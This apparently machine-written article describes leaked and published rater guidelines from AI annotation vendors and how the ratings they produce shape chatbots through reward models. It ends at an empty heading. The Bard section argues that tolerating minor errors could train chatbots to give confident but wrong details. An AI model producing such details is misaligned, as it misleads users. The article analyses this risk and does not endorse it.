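# Leaked rater instructions and internal documents from AI annotation vendors

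## What rater instructions are and how they reach a chatbot

Rater instructions are the written rules that tell paid workers, called raters, how to judge an AI chatbot's answers. Chatbot developers need many of these judgments to train and check their models, and they often buy the work from outside firms called annotation vendors, such as Scale AI, Appen and GlobalLogic. Workers who write or rewrite answers are called writers. Each project has its own document, called the project guidelines, that explains how to do the task and what counts as a good answer.

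These documents rarely leave the companies that use them, but guidance for raters of Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini, reached reporters, and Scale AI left project files for several clients open on Google Docs. Following a single task through the process helps show why the wording of these documents matters.

### From an order to a recorded rating

The process begins when a company buys data from a vendor. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training chatbots with human feedback, puts a typical contract at about $500,000. The data arrives in several batches, and much of the early material is thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. They settle the detailed instructions after they sign. At DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, a research team that wants such data picks from a list of approved vendors and first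 runs a small pilot to test whether workers understand the instructions and how long the task takes. Partnership on AI's *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration* describes this procedure and a checklist that the two organisations drew up because researchers kept asking what would make instructions clear enough.

The best record of the middle of the process comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which published its guidelines together with the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers some 40,000 tasks. In each one, two language models from a pool of 17 had answered the same prompt, usually at the end of a longer conversation. Scale AI recruited and managed the raters for general, scientific and coding prompts, and a second vendor, Translated, did so for prompts in languages other than English. Scientific prompts went to people with a relevant degree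 and coding prompts to people who had worked as software engineers. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part.

A rater on this project first checks whether the task is valid, and skips it if, for instance, the prompt contains someone's private data or asks for medical advice. The rater then scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. Next, the rater compares the two answers side by side and says which is better and whether it is slightly better, better or much better. The rater can also declare both answers invalid. The rater then adds a sentence or two of justification. Raters may use search engines but not chatbots.

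NVIDIA filtered and averaged the raters' judgments before training a model on them. Three to five raters independently judged each pair of answers. NVIDIA discarded a pair if any rater had called both answers invalid. For each remaining pair, it took the three judgments closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three were too far apart, and otherwise rounded their average. It kept pairs that averaged out to a tie in the published data but did not use them to train the reward model.

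The choice of vendor seems to affect how raters judge. Judgments from Scale AI's raters clustered around "better" for one answer or the other, while those from Translated's raters clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, openly or tacitly, to judge more firmly. They also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the two answers closer in quality. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

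Google's arrangements for Bard had the same links, though the workers saw much less of them. In *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported for Bloomberg that raters employed by Appen compared pairs of answers, while workers at the consulting firm Accenture wrote their own, such as a poem about dragons in Shakespearean style or corrections to computer code. The contractors told her that they never heard from Google directly about this work. They could comment on individual tasks, but they did not know which system had produced the answers or where their feedback went.

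### Three uses of the work

Developers use raters' labour for three separate purposes, so it matters a good deal where the feedback goes. One OpenAI project included all three. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which merely continued text, into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork.

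The contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. Guidelines affect the chatbot quite directly at this step, because if they call for short answers, the contractors write short answers and the model copies them.

Then the contractors acted as raters and ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced far more comparisons. OpenAI used these comparisons, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a number, how much raters would like the answer. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training procedure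 adjusted the chatbot to raise its scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started. No human judged the answers during that step. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Meta later used it on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports over a million comparisons by people following the company's guidelines, which had separate rules for helpfulness and safety.

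The remaining use is evaluation. Raters compared the finished model with older ones on prompts from customers whose text was not used in training, and preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Developers can use scores like these to judge whether a model has improved and decide what to do next, but they don't train models on them.

A rater's screen may look the same whether the work is for training or evaluation, and a leaked manual may not state which, but the rules can differ. OpenAI told raters producing training data for InstructGPT to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation it reversed the order because truthfulness and harmlessness were, as Ouyang and colleagues wrote, "what we really care about". A reader who had found only one of these documents would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The purpose of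 the ratings also matters in Google's case, because the company has said that its ratings do not directly affect its models' output.

### How one sentence changes a label

The link between a comparison and a reward model is a short formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater picks A. The reward model gives the answers scores, r(A) and r(B), which are meant to be higher for answers raters like. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Here z is r(A) − r(B). If the two rewards are equal, z is 0 and the probability is one half. If A's reward is higher by 2, the probability is about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't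 change it.

The formula doesn't define what makes an answer good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, interprets the reward as standing for whatever aspects of an answer the raters actually used to judge it. Project guidelines are meant to specify those aspects in advance.

Take an invented case. A user asks who Marie Curie was. Answer A is full, well organised and pleasant to read, but it dates her second Nobel Prize to 1910 when the year was 1911. Answer B is thin and rather dry, and everything in it is true. Under guidelines that put accuracy first, a careful rater looks up the date and picks B. Now add one sentence: ignore minor factual errors. The wrong year no longer counts, nothing else speaks for B, and the same careful rater picks A. (Google's guidelines for Bard contained an example that treated a wrong film date in much this way.)

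Suppose the reward model, before training on this pair, gives A a reward of 0.4 and B a reward of 0.9. The gap is −0.5, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 0.38. The loss, −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), compares this prediction with the recorded label and is large when the model gave the winner a low probability. Each training step lowers the loss by raising the winner's reward and lowering the loser's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the loser. A step size of 1, applied directly to the two rewards, gives the following figures.

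| Guideline | Label | Loss before the step | Push on r(A) | Push on r(B) | P(A preferred to B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy comes first | B wins | 0.47 | −0.38 | +0.38 | 0.22 |
| Ignore minor factual errors | A wins | 0.97 | +0.62 | −0.62 | 0.68 |

In practice the step changes the millions or billions of internal settings that produce the rewards, so it also affects the rewards for other answers that resemble A and B. The reward model is trained only on the texts and the labels, not the guidelines. Over thousands of similar pairs, it will learn to reward fullness and polish and not to penalize a wrong year. The sentence removes a penalty for errors but doesn't reward them. Errors would become more common only if they tend to accompany something raters do reward, such as length or a confident tone. That is a plausible worry, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists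 the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data.

It also isn't obvious that every such sentence is bad. NVIDIA's guidelines tell raters to judge mistakes by their effect rather than their number, using the example of a user who asks who won Euro 2024. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names England. The first answer should win despite having more errors, because it gets right what the user asked. Few people would object to that, but it is harder to decide which errors are minor, and for that a rater depends on the examples in the guidelines.

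Real labels are also noisier than the Curie case suggests. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a new sentence in the guidelines shifts the share of raters who pick A but seldom makes them all switch. Some labels may not reflect settled judgments. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data and found that the majority verdict on whether a prompt's content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a position paper, and it concerns judgments about values, on which people waver more than they do on dates, but it is still a reason not to treat the guidelines as the only influence on a label.

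### The documents, and why companies keep them secret

Project guidelines are the central document. They define a good answer, set priorities among criteria, and explain how to break ties. NVIDIA's guidelines rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length matters only when everything else is equal, and raters should then slightly prefer the shorter answer. This instruction can work against raters' well-known tendency to favour long answers.

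A rubric is a table that describes what earns each score on each dimension. In NVIDIA's rubric for correctness, an answer that scores 4 may leave out a little but may not contain anything misleading or made up, and an answer with small inventions can score at most 3. If the rubric is taken literally, the answer with the wrong Nobel year would lose two points out of five, so a rubric can differ greatly from a rule to overlook small errors.

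Example sheets apply the rules to sample answers and often list common mistakes for workers to avoid. Partnership on AI found that DeepMind's researchers did not always want a list of mistakes, because there may be none to list when a project aims to capture people's instinctive reactions. The contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, received a training video along with a detailed instruction document.

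Workers learn of rule changes through update notices. OpenAI revised its InstructGPT instructions during the project, partly because some were confusing or inconsistent and partly because the researchers had changed their minds about what to measure. A leaked manual therefore records the rules on one date, which may not be the rules in force when most of the data was collected.

Trackers are spreadsheets or databases in which a vendor records who works on a project and how well. Vendors have checked workers' performance since the trade in preference data began. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, Scale AI mixed tasks with known answers with real ones and kept a running estimate of each worker's reliability. A tracker contains little about what makes a good answer, but it can show how a vendor enforced the rules, and it may include workers'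 personal information.

The way the business works suggests several reasons for companies to keep this material private. Guidelines specify how a product should behave, including the faults its maker is trying to correct, and a competitor could learn from them. The tasks contain answers from models that may not have been released yet. Label Studio warns that passing such answers through a vendor's systems creates legal and competitive risks even before rating begins, though it sells annotation software and so benefits when outside vendors look risky. The danger grows when one vendor serves rivals. Scale AI worked for Google, Meta and xAI at the same time, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale AI. A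 vendor could lose clients if it fails to keep their secrets separate. According to Lambert, contracts also often forbid the buyer from releasing some of the data.

Companies can still choose to publish their rater instructions. NVIDIA published its full guidelines for work that Scale AI had staffed. OpenAI put the complete InstructGPT instructions online in 2022 and later deleted them, but they remain available because Lambert recovered a copy and posted it on his site.

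## How the documents became public

Apart from the few that companies published themselves, rater instructions have become public in three ways. Scale AI left project files where anyone with the web address could open them. Workers passed documents to reporters. People also put copies on document-sharing sites such as Scribd, sometimes without saying where they came from.

How a document became public limits what outsiders can check. When a reporter finds a file in the vendor's own Google Docs system, there is little doubt whose it is, but nobody else can read it once the vendor closes access. A reporter who gets a document from a worker can question that worker and ask the company about it, though readers often see only a few quoted sentences. Readers of an uploaded copy have the whole text but may not know who wrote it or whether someone changed it.

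### Scale AI's open files

Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI was managing work for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs files that anyone with the link could read and, in some cases, edit. Its reporters reviewed 85 files, which came to thousands of pages.

At least seven of the files were instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. They described weaknesses in Bard, such as trouble with complex questions, and how workers should address them. According to TechRepublic's summary, the Meta files included labelled audio clips for training chatbots to speak and standards for how expressive the speech should be. The xAI files covered at least ten projects, including Project Xylophone, which had a list of 700 prompts for improving the chatbot's conversation. Spreadsheets that Scale had left open to the public also listed workers' private email addresses next to judgments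 of their work.

Business Insider found no sign that anyone had broken into Scale's systems. The files could be opened through public links, which makes it hard to say who else read them, because opening a public link doesn't leave the kind of evidence that using a stolen password does.

For someone studying rater instructions, an accidental exposure like this is less selective than a leak by a worker, who may choose to hand over the most embarrassing page. At Scale, reporters could read any file the links led to, including dull ones. But they saw only the files they found, and nobody outside Scale knows what share of its project documents the 85 represent.

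An outsider could have altered a rule in the editable files before a reporter copied it. The risk is probably small, because workers used these manuals daily and would likely have noticed a strange instruction. Google Docs also keeps a history of changes that anyone with editing rights can inspect.

### Why anyone could open them

The documents became public partly because Scale had so many contractors, at least 240,000 according to Business Insider. Many of them used private Gmail addresses rather than company accounts, and they moved between projects as clients placed and ended orders.

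Google Docs offers two basic ways to share a file with workers. The owner can name each account that may open it, or let anyone with the link open it. In a hypothetical project with 3,000 workers and 40 files, granting access file by file would require 120,000 separate permissions. A mailing group would cut this to 3,000 entries, but someone would still have to add each new worker and remove each one who leaves. With an open link, the manager only has to paste the address into a message.

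Managing access person by person takes effort, which is a good reason to use open links. The practice spreads because a manual usually links to other files, such as a sheet of examples, a list of prompts or a folder of audio clips. If one of those files is restricted, some workers will get an error when they click on it, so whoever runs the project has a reason to open that file too. A person with a single address can then move from file to file. Some of the Meta documents, for instance, led to audio samples.

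Open links also keep working after a worker leaves. Unlike a restricted file, a file with an open link has no list from which a manager can remove one name, so the vendor can shut out a former worker only by changing the setting for everyone or moving the text to a new file. Contractors told Business Insider that they could still open documents from projects they no longer worked on. They would also have seen anything Scale added later.

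One contractor called the arrangement "incredibly janky". Scale could have charged clients as rich as Google and Meta for a closed system, but it chose speed and low overhead. The confidentiality of its clients' manuals then depended on hundreds of thousands of people not sharing a web address.

### Clients behind codenames

Scale gave its projects codenames so that workers would not know which company they were working for, but TechRepublic noted that some files still carried Google's branding. Contractors told Business Insider that they could often recognise a client from the kind of task or the phrasing of the instructions, and that some of them asked the chatbot which model it was.

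A client's logo on a confidential manual is strong evidence of who the client is, but a chatbot's answer about its own identity is weaker evidence because chatbots learn from text that other chatbots wrote and sometimes name the wrong maker. Raters on Google's projects ran into this problem in 2023, when one of them received a long answer that began by referring to a knowledge cutoff in September 2021, a phrase that people associated with OpenAI's GPT-4. Google told Alba that it did not train Bard on data from ChatGPT or from ShareGPT, a site where users post their ChatGPT conversations, and the raters never learned why the phrase was there.

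A similar clue proved right the following year, when raters working on Gemini began to notice references to Claude, a chatbot made by Google's rival Anthropic, on the internal Google platform where they compared answers. Google DeepMind confirmed that it compares its models with those of other companies. Without such a reply, even a worker's good guess about the client remains unconfirmed.

### How Scale and its clients responded

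Scale told Business Insider that it was conducting a thorough investigation and had disabled public sharing of documents from the systems it manages. The company in effect accepted that the files were its own, but it did not confirm the wording of any particular manual. Disabling public sharing also removed the easiest way to check the story, so readers who did not save copies now depend on Business Insider's description.

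Meta declined to comment, while Google and xAI did not respond. TechRepublic reports these responses the wrong way round, so it is better to consult the original report where possible. A client's silence is weak evidence for or against a document being genuine, because a company that has promised its suppliers secrecy may refuse to discuss a real document, and a press office may ignore questions about a false one.

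Scale was already losing business when TechRepublic reported on the open files on 25 June. Metz had reported OpenAI's withdrawal on 19 June, and TechRepublic described that withdrawal as having gone on for months. Clients already had a reason to leave, because Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in Scale and recruited its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Companies that sent Scale their instructions were therefore sending them to a firm closely tied to a competitor. TechRepublic also cited a Reuters report that Google and Microsoft were pulling back, which neither company had confirmed. The open files may have hastened these decisions, but there is no public evidence that they caused them.

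### Documents that workers gave to reporters

Bloomberg's July 2023 report on Bard remains the most useful disclosure by workers, because Bloomberg published the instructions along with the article. Anyone could check the article's quotations against the original pages, and other journalists could use the documents directly. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes a task that Bloomberg's article does not mention, in which workers received a question, a chatbot's answer and a few AI-generated sentences with their sources.

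Most of Alba's sources withheld their names because they feared for their jobs. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen worker, had used his own name in May 2023 when he wrote to Congress that the pace of the work could make Bard dangerous. In June Appen told six of its workers on Google projects that it had eliminated their positions because of business conditions. They complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to organise, and alleged that the letter had led Appen to dismiss them illegally for organising. All six got their jobs back before the end of the month. Google called the matter a dispute between Appen and its workers, and Appen did not answer Alba's questions about it. The case was about organising, not leaked documents, but it helps explain why so many sources stay anonymous. Their anonymity leaves readers unable to judge what a source knew or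 wanted.

Google told Alba that some of the workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating other qualities, such as tone and presentation. It also disputed the workers' claim that an automated system flagged them for going too slowly. Alba reported no denial that the instructions were real, and Google's explanation of the ratings more or less conceded that they were.

TechCrunch published two reports on Gemini in December 2024, both of which gave outsiders limited material to examine. One concerned a notice to raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. The notice stopped them, in most cases, from skipping prompts that required expertise they lacked. Android Authority quoted short passages of the old and new wording, so readers can see what changed. Its article described GlobalLogic as sharing the rules with its workers, while Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force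 contractors to review AI responses* traced the rules to a directive from Google that reached the workers through the vendor. The difference bears on whether Google or GlobalLogic wrote the rule.

According to Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers*, which reposts an article from the technology site Engadget, Google replied to Engadget by describing in general terms the wide range of tasks that its raters perform across its products. In that reply, Google neither confirmed nor denied the notice. Engadget, Techzine and Android Authority all relied on TechCrunch, which had seen the notice, so their articles don't independently confirm it.

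The other TechCrunch report rested on internal correspondence about raters comparing Gemini's answers with Claude's. Techzine calls the material correspondence, while The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests* refers to internal documents. Such messages can be good evidence of what raters were doing even if they don't contain the full rules raters had to follow. Google DeepMind confirmed the comparisons, so the evidence that they took place is strong. Its spokesperson added that the company does not use Anthropic's models to improve Gemini directly, which would break Anthropic's terms of service.

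### OpenAI's guides in 2026

The most recent disclosures concern ChatGPT. On 14 September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported on Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. Cox (2026) writes in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that the site had seen instruction guides, the rating system, Slack channels and real prompts. He also spoke to a person who works with the prompts.

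A rater on the project reads a user's prompt and summarises what the user seems to want, which means settling on an interpretation before rating and critiquing several answers. One of the guides requires an excellent answer to grasp the user's intent, give accurate help, and be clear, natural and "appropriately warm". The documents also show raters training ChatGPT to flatter users less and not to present itself as human. Raters therefore have to reward warmth but penalise too much of it, and the quoted passages don't specify how much warmth is excessive.

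404 Media quoted from the guides but did not reproduce any users' prompts, to protect its source. The prompts are also private. Raters don't see usernames, but some tasks come with a summary of the user's earlier requests, which can include where the person lives. The guide tells raters to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise safety concerns. OpenAI told Cox that software called Privacy Filter removes personal details before raters see a conversation, but acknowledged that it misses some. In explaining this, OpenAI confirmed that people outside the company read users' chats, but it did not confirm the text of the guides.

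Eight days later the site published *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), for which it had obtained further internal documents and interviewed three contractors on various OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than 10,000 people. One document set out rules for reviewers, who check other workers' ratings. Reviewers have to look for signs that a rater used AI, but they must not use detection software, which the document describes as unreliable, or any AI themselves, including the writing assistant Grammarly and machine translation. They also must not tell a rater why they are suspicious, because the rater could then hide the signs better.

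The ban on AI in the documents is unusually well supported for a leak. All three contractors described the same ban for reviewers. Two of them had worked for Mercor, a vendor that supplies people for this work. Mercor told the site that its contracts forbid workers to complete projects with large language models and that it removes anyone it catches. Mercor did not comment on the stranger rules, such as the one about keeping the reasons for suspicion secret, so the document is the only evidence for them.

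International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* repeats 404 Media's quotations and adds that a firm called Crossing Hurdles has recruited people for Project Lily. Nothing in the article indicates that the outlet saw the documents itself.

### Copies on the open web

The guidelines for a project called Bee Pollination became public when someone uploaded them to Scribd. The name looks like a vendor's codename and doesn't identify a client, and the upload doesn't show who wrote the guidelines. An upload date shows only that this version was finished by then, and it could have been written months or years earlier. A reader can compare the terms and scoring scales with those in documents of known origin, and a worker from the project might recognise the text. A close match would show that the author was familiar with annotation work, but the document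 could still be a draft, a training exercise or a copy with pages missing.

Other copies on the web have clearer origins. Lambert's copy of the InstructGPT instructions is also a repost, but OpenAI itself published the original, so there is little doubt about who wrote it.

In April 2025 Search Engine Land, a trade publication about web search, summarised a leaked 170-page Apple manual for rating the company's digital assistant. The document was titled Preference Ranking V3.3 Vendor, dated 27 January and marked as confidential to Apple. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) says that the file came from an anonymous tip and that Search Engine Land did not post it. Version 3.1 had already been on the web for some time, so readers could compare the summary with the older text. This would expose a crude fake, but could not show whether a particular rule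 was new in version 3.3.

Apple released version 3.1 on 23 September 2024, version 3.2 internally on 11 November, and version 3.3 on 27 January 2025. By February 2025, the public copy, version 3.1, was two versions out of date.

Apple's guidelines leaked again later that year, to Politico. They came from TransPerfect, a vendor with about 200 people working on Apple's assistant in Barcelona. Politico compared guidelines from 2024 with an update from March 2025 and reported changes that appeared to favour the Trump administration. Apple and TransPerfect both denied a change in policy but, as AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* points out, they did not deny that the guidelines change regularly. AppleInsider clearly thinks Politico read too much into the update. It may be right about the motive, which is hard to establish from a manual because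 manuals seldom explain why a rule was changed.

Leaks can eventually persuade a company to publish the documents itself. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results leaked repeatedly until Google began publishing them. Google has not published its instructions for chatbot raters.

### Provenance of each document

In the table, "confirmed" refers to what a company said about the document or the work it describes. No company in the table is known to have authenticated a leaked text word for word. The dates of writing are incomplete, and those for the Scale files are mostly inferred. Google dropped the name Bard in February 2024, so manuals that refer to Bard were probably written before then, which would make them well over a year old when Business Insider described them.

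| Document | Date written | Date public | Route | Named client | Who has seen the full text | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard rater instructions | Not known | July 2023 | Workers to Bloomberg | Google | Anyone, through Bloomberg's copy | Google explained the ratings and did not deny the text |
| Gemini notice on skipping prompts | Probably December 2024 | December 2024 | Disclosure to TechCrunch | Google | TechCrunch and workers | Google replied only in general terms |
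| Messages on comparing Gemini with Claude | Probably late 2024 | December 2024 | Disclosure to TechCrunch | Google | TechCrunch and workers | Google DeepMind confirmed the comparisons |
| Apple Preference Ranking, version 3.1 | September 2024 | By April 2025 | Copy on the web | Apple | Anyone who finds the copy | No known confirmation |
| Apple Preference Ranking, version 3.3 | January 2025 | April 2025 | Anonymous tip | Apple | Search Engine Land | No known confirmation |
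| Apple guidelines at TransPerfect | 2024, with an update in March 2025 | September 2025 | Leak to Politico | Apple | Politico and workers | Both firms denied a policy change, but not the updates |
| Scale AI project files | Mostly unknown; Bard manuals probably before February 2024 | June 2025 | Open Google Docs links | Google, Meta, xAI | Business Insider and anyone who had the links | Scale in effect accepted the files as its own; the clients did not |
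| Project Lily guides | Not known | 14 September 2026 | Disclosure to 404 Media | OpenAI | 404 Media and workers | OpenAI confirmed the review of chats |
| Rules for reviewers on OpenAI projects | Not known | 22 September 2026 | Disclosure to 404 Media | OpenAI | 404 Media and workers | Mercor confirmed its ban on using AI |
| Bee Pollination guidelines | Not known | Not known | Upload to Scribd | None confirmed | Anyone with access to Scribd | No known confirmation |

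## What Google's instructions told raters of Bard and Gemini to reward

Raters told Alba that they began receiving AI tasks in January 2023, while Google was preparing Bard for the public. In one task, an Appen rater compared two answers about the latest news on Florida's ban on gender-affirming care and judged them on helpfulness and relevance. In others, raters had to decide whether an answer contained verifiable evidence. The standard of accuracy depended on the task, since raters could let a small mistake pass when judging helpfulness but had to compare sentences with their sources when judging evidence.

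### Judging whether an answer was helpful

Google gave raters six-point guidelines for helpfulness, which included specificity, freshness and coherence. In the ordinary sense of these words, a helpful answer gives names, dates and figures, is current, and makes sense as a whole.

One answer that came up in the raters' work failed badly on coherence. A user had asked for the best words that the letters k, e, g, a, o, g and w could make, and the chatbot listed 43. The first was "wagon", which needs an n that the user hadn't supplied, and the other 42 were all "WOKE". A rater could see both faults without a web search, but most errors are harder to spot.

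Raters also had to make sure that answers did not contain "harmful, offensive, or overly sexual content" or "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". But Google let them check accuracy using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

An answer about a medicine or a state law might contain 20 claims. A rater in a hurry can search for one or two of them and will probably choose the ones that look odd. The rater is therefore much less likely to catch a plausible mistake on an unfamiliar subject than an error that clashes with what they already know. Bard's raters judged many subjects in which they had no training, and some had moved from rating Google's search results. According to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, raters said they couldn't properly research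 which of two answers was better, especially on technical topics.

The rule is reasonable if other raters check the facts, since helpfulness is only one of the qualities Google wanted to measure and it would be wasteful for everyone to fact-check. It works less well if nobody else checks the same answers. Google has not said how many of the answers rated for helpfulness were also fact-checked.

### The "Moonwalker" example

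The guidelines included a sample answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" The answer said that Jackson starred in the film "Moonwalker" and gave its release date as 1983, but the film came out in 1988. The guidelines described the date as "verifiably incorrect" but called the error "minor in the context of answering the question".

A quick search would have turned up the film's correct year, and whoever wrote the example plainly knew it. The example therefore goes further than the rule about fact checks, which affects which errors a rater finds. It shows how little an error may matter even after the rater has found it.

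How much the wrong date matters depends on the question. If the user had asked when "Moonwalker" came out, an answer of 1983 would have been useless. NVIDIA's guidelines use the same reasoning in their example about the winner of Euro 2024. But NVIDIA's raters also score each answer separately for correctness, and even a small invention lowers that score, so the error is still recorded. Alba mentions no separate correctness score in Google's helpfulness task, so a rater who followed the "Moonwalker" example may have left no record of the mistake.

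The example also has an awkward relationship with specificity. An answer that leaves out the release date contains no error, but it is less specific. Suppose that including a date raises an answer's score by s, and that a wrong date lowers it by c if the rater notices. If the chatbot's date is right with probability p, and the rater notices a wrong one with probability d, then including the date changes the expected score by

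s − (1 − p) × d × c

In this example, a chatbot has an even chance of getting the date right, so p is 0.5, and s is 0.2. These figures are invented because Google has not published any weights.

| How raters treat the date | d | c | Expected change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| They check every date and penalise errors heavily | 1 | 1 | −0.30 |
| They do a quick search that catches 30% of wrong dates | 0.3 | 1 | +0.05 |
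| They catch every wrong date but treat it as minor | 1 | 0.1 | +0.15 |

In the first row, the chatbot does better by leaving out a date it doesn't know. In every other row it does better by guessing, even though half its guesses are wrong. A developer that trained a chatbot on such scores could teach it to fill its answers with unreliable details without asking for errors. Google disputes that its ratings have this kind of direct effect.

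### Checking an answer against its sources

The evidence task relied less on raters' general impressions. Raters received AI-generated sentences along with their sources and had to look for two faults. Popular Science quotes a warning in Google's document that answers would often "misrepresent the information" in the evidence or add information that was not there.

One of Google's examples concerned lisinopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. Alba says it discussed evidence that a rater could use to determine the right dosages, while Popular Science says the rater had to judge whether Bard's dosage recommendations were helpful and true. These are different tasks, because a careful reader can tell whether a leaflet supports a sentence, but judging whether the dose is right takes medical knowledge.

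The following invented cases show how a sentence can pass one test and fail the other.

| Source | Sentence in the answer | Does the source support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical leaflet that says adults usually start on 10 mg once a day | Adults usually start on 10 mg once a day | Yes | Yes |
| The same leaflet | Adults usually start on 10 mg three times a day | No, it misrepresents the leaflet | No |
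| The same leaflet, which doesn't mention side effects | Lisinopril can cause a dry cough | No, it adds information | Yes |
| A forum post that says adults usually start on 100 mg | Adults usually start on 100 mg | Yes | No |

The forum post is the most worrying case, because a rater who does the task perfectly will approve a dangerous sentence. Whether this could happen depends on which sources raters had to accept. Allison Harbin, who worked on Gemini through GlobalLogic, alleges in The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* that Reddit comments and YouTube videos counted as valid sources during her time there. GlobalLogic's executives did not respond to the newspaper's interview request. Her claim is about a later period than the Bard guidance, and the article doesn't quote a written rule to confirm it.

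Google was more cautious about medicine when it asked its own employees to help with Bard. Search Engine Land reports that employees could rewrite poor answers in a neutral tone, but Google told them to give a thumbs down to answers that offered medical, legal or financial advice, not rewrite them. Writing medical advice carries a different risk from rating it, because an employee's mistake would go straight into the new answer. Still, Google evidently thought ordinary employees should stay away from the content of such advice, while it gave contractors a drug dosage as a practice example.

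Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, questioned whether a chatbot should handle these questions at all. She told Alba that it made little sense for one system to give both weather forecasts and advice on medication doses, and that the people who had to make its answers less terrible had "an impossible job".

People can miss errors even when they only have to compare a text with its source. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined DeFacto, an earlier dataset in which people had judged whether summaries were consistent with the articles they summarised. A language model listed as many possible errors as it could, and human reviewers then removed the false alarms. Of 500 summaries that DeFacto labelled consistent, 128 contained at least one inconsistency with the source. The total number of known errors rose from 1,627 to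 2,131. The reviewers could not decide whether some of the errors the model listed were real, so even the corrected labels aren't final.

Google was probably right to give raters particular sentences to judge, because a person who judges a long text as a whole can easily let several well-supported sentences make up for one that has no support. *Averaging Bias* (2026) tests judgments of summaries sentence by sentence. In its check of 492 sentences, an annotator and the best AI judge still disagreed on between 10% and 14% of them, depending on the dataset, so the answer isn't always obvious even for a single sentence.

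### Does this reward answers that only seem true?

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute and a former AI ethicist at Google, objected to the "Moonwalker" example. She told Alba it was troubling that the chatbot got "main facts" wrong, even when the inaccuracy seemed small. She feared such guidance would make these tools more likely to "look like they're giving details that are correct, but are not".

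The guidelines call the release date minor, but Hanna counts it among the main facts. The guidelines seem right for a reader who wants to know who Michael Jackson was. Her argument is stronger when applied to many answers. A reader who sees an exact year will usually assume that the writer checked it, and will trust the next exact year a little more. If raters overlook thousands of such errors, chatbots can become less trustworthy even though each error does no harm in its own answer.

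The computer scientist Laura Edelson told Alba that Bard and ChatGPT depended on text from the internet and on data labelled by low-paid workers. That reliance on labelled data is a reason to care about what the labels reward. Edelson is sometimes mentioned alongside Hanna in discussions of the guidance, but her comments to Alba were not about it, and she did not say that Google's instructions rewarded falsehoods.

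Google replied that some of the worried workers may have been rating tone and presentation instead. This is plausible, since a rater can judge whether an answer is too long or too stiff without looking up every date. Google also said that raters deliberately used a sliding scale because it gave more precise feedback. Such a scale lets a rater mark an answer down slightly for a small mistake without failing it.

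However, Google's reply only partly fits the quoted instructions. The helpfulness guidelines covered accuracy as well as tone. They explicitly barred inaccurate and misleading information, but allowed raters to judge accuracy lightly. Google's defence also assumes that people can judge presentation and accuracy separately, which researchers have tested.

### Whether raters notice errors in confident prose

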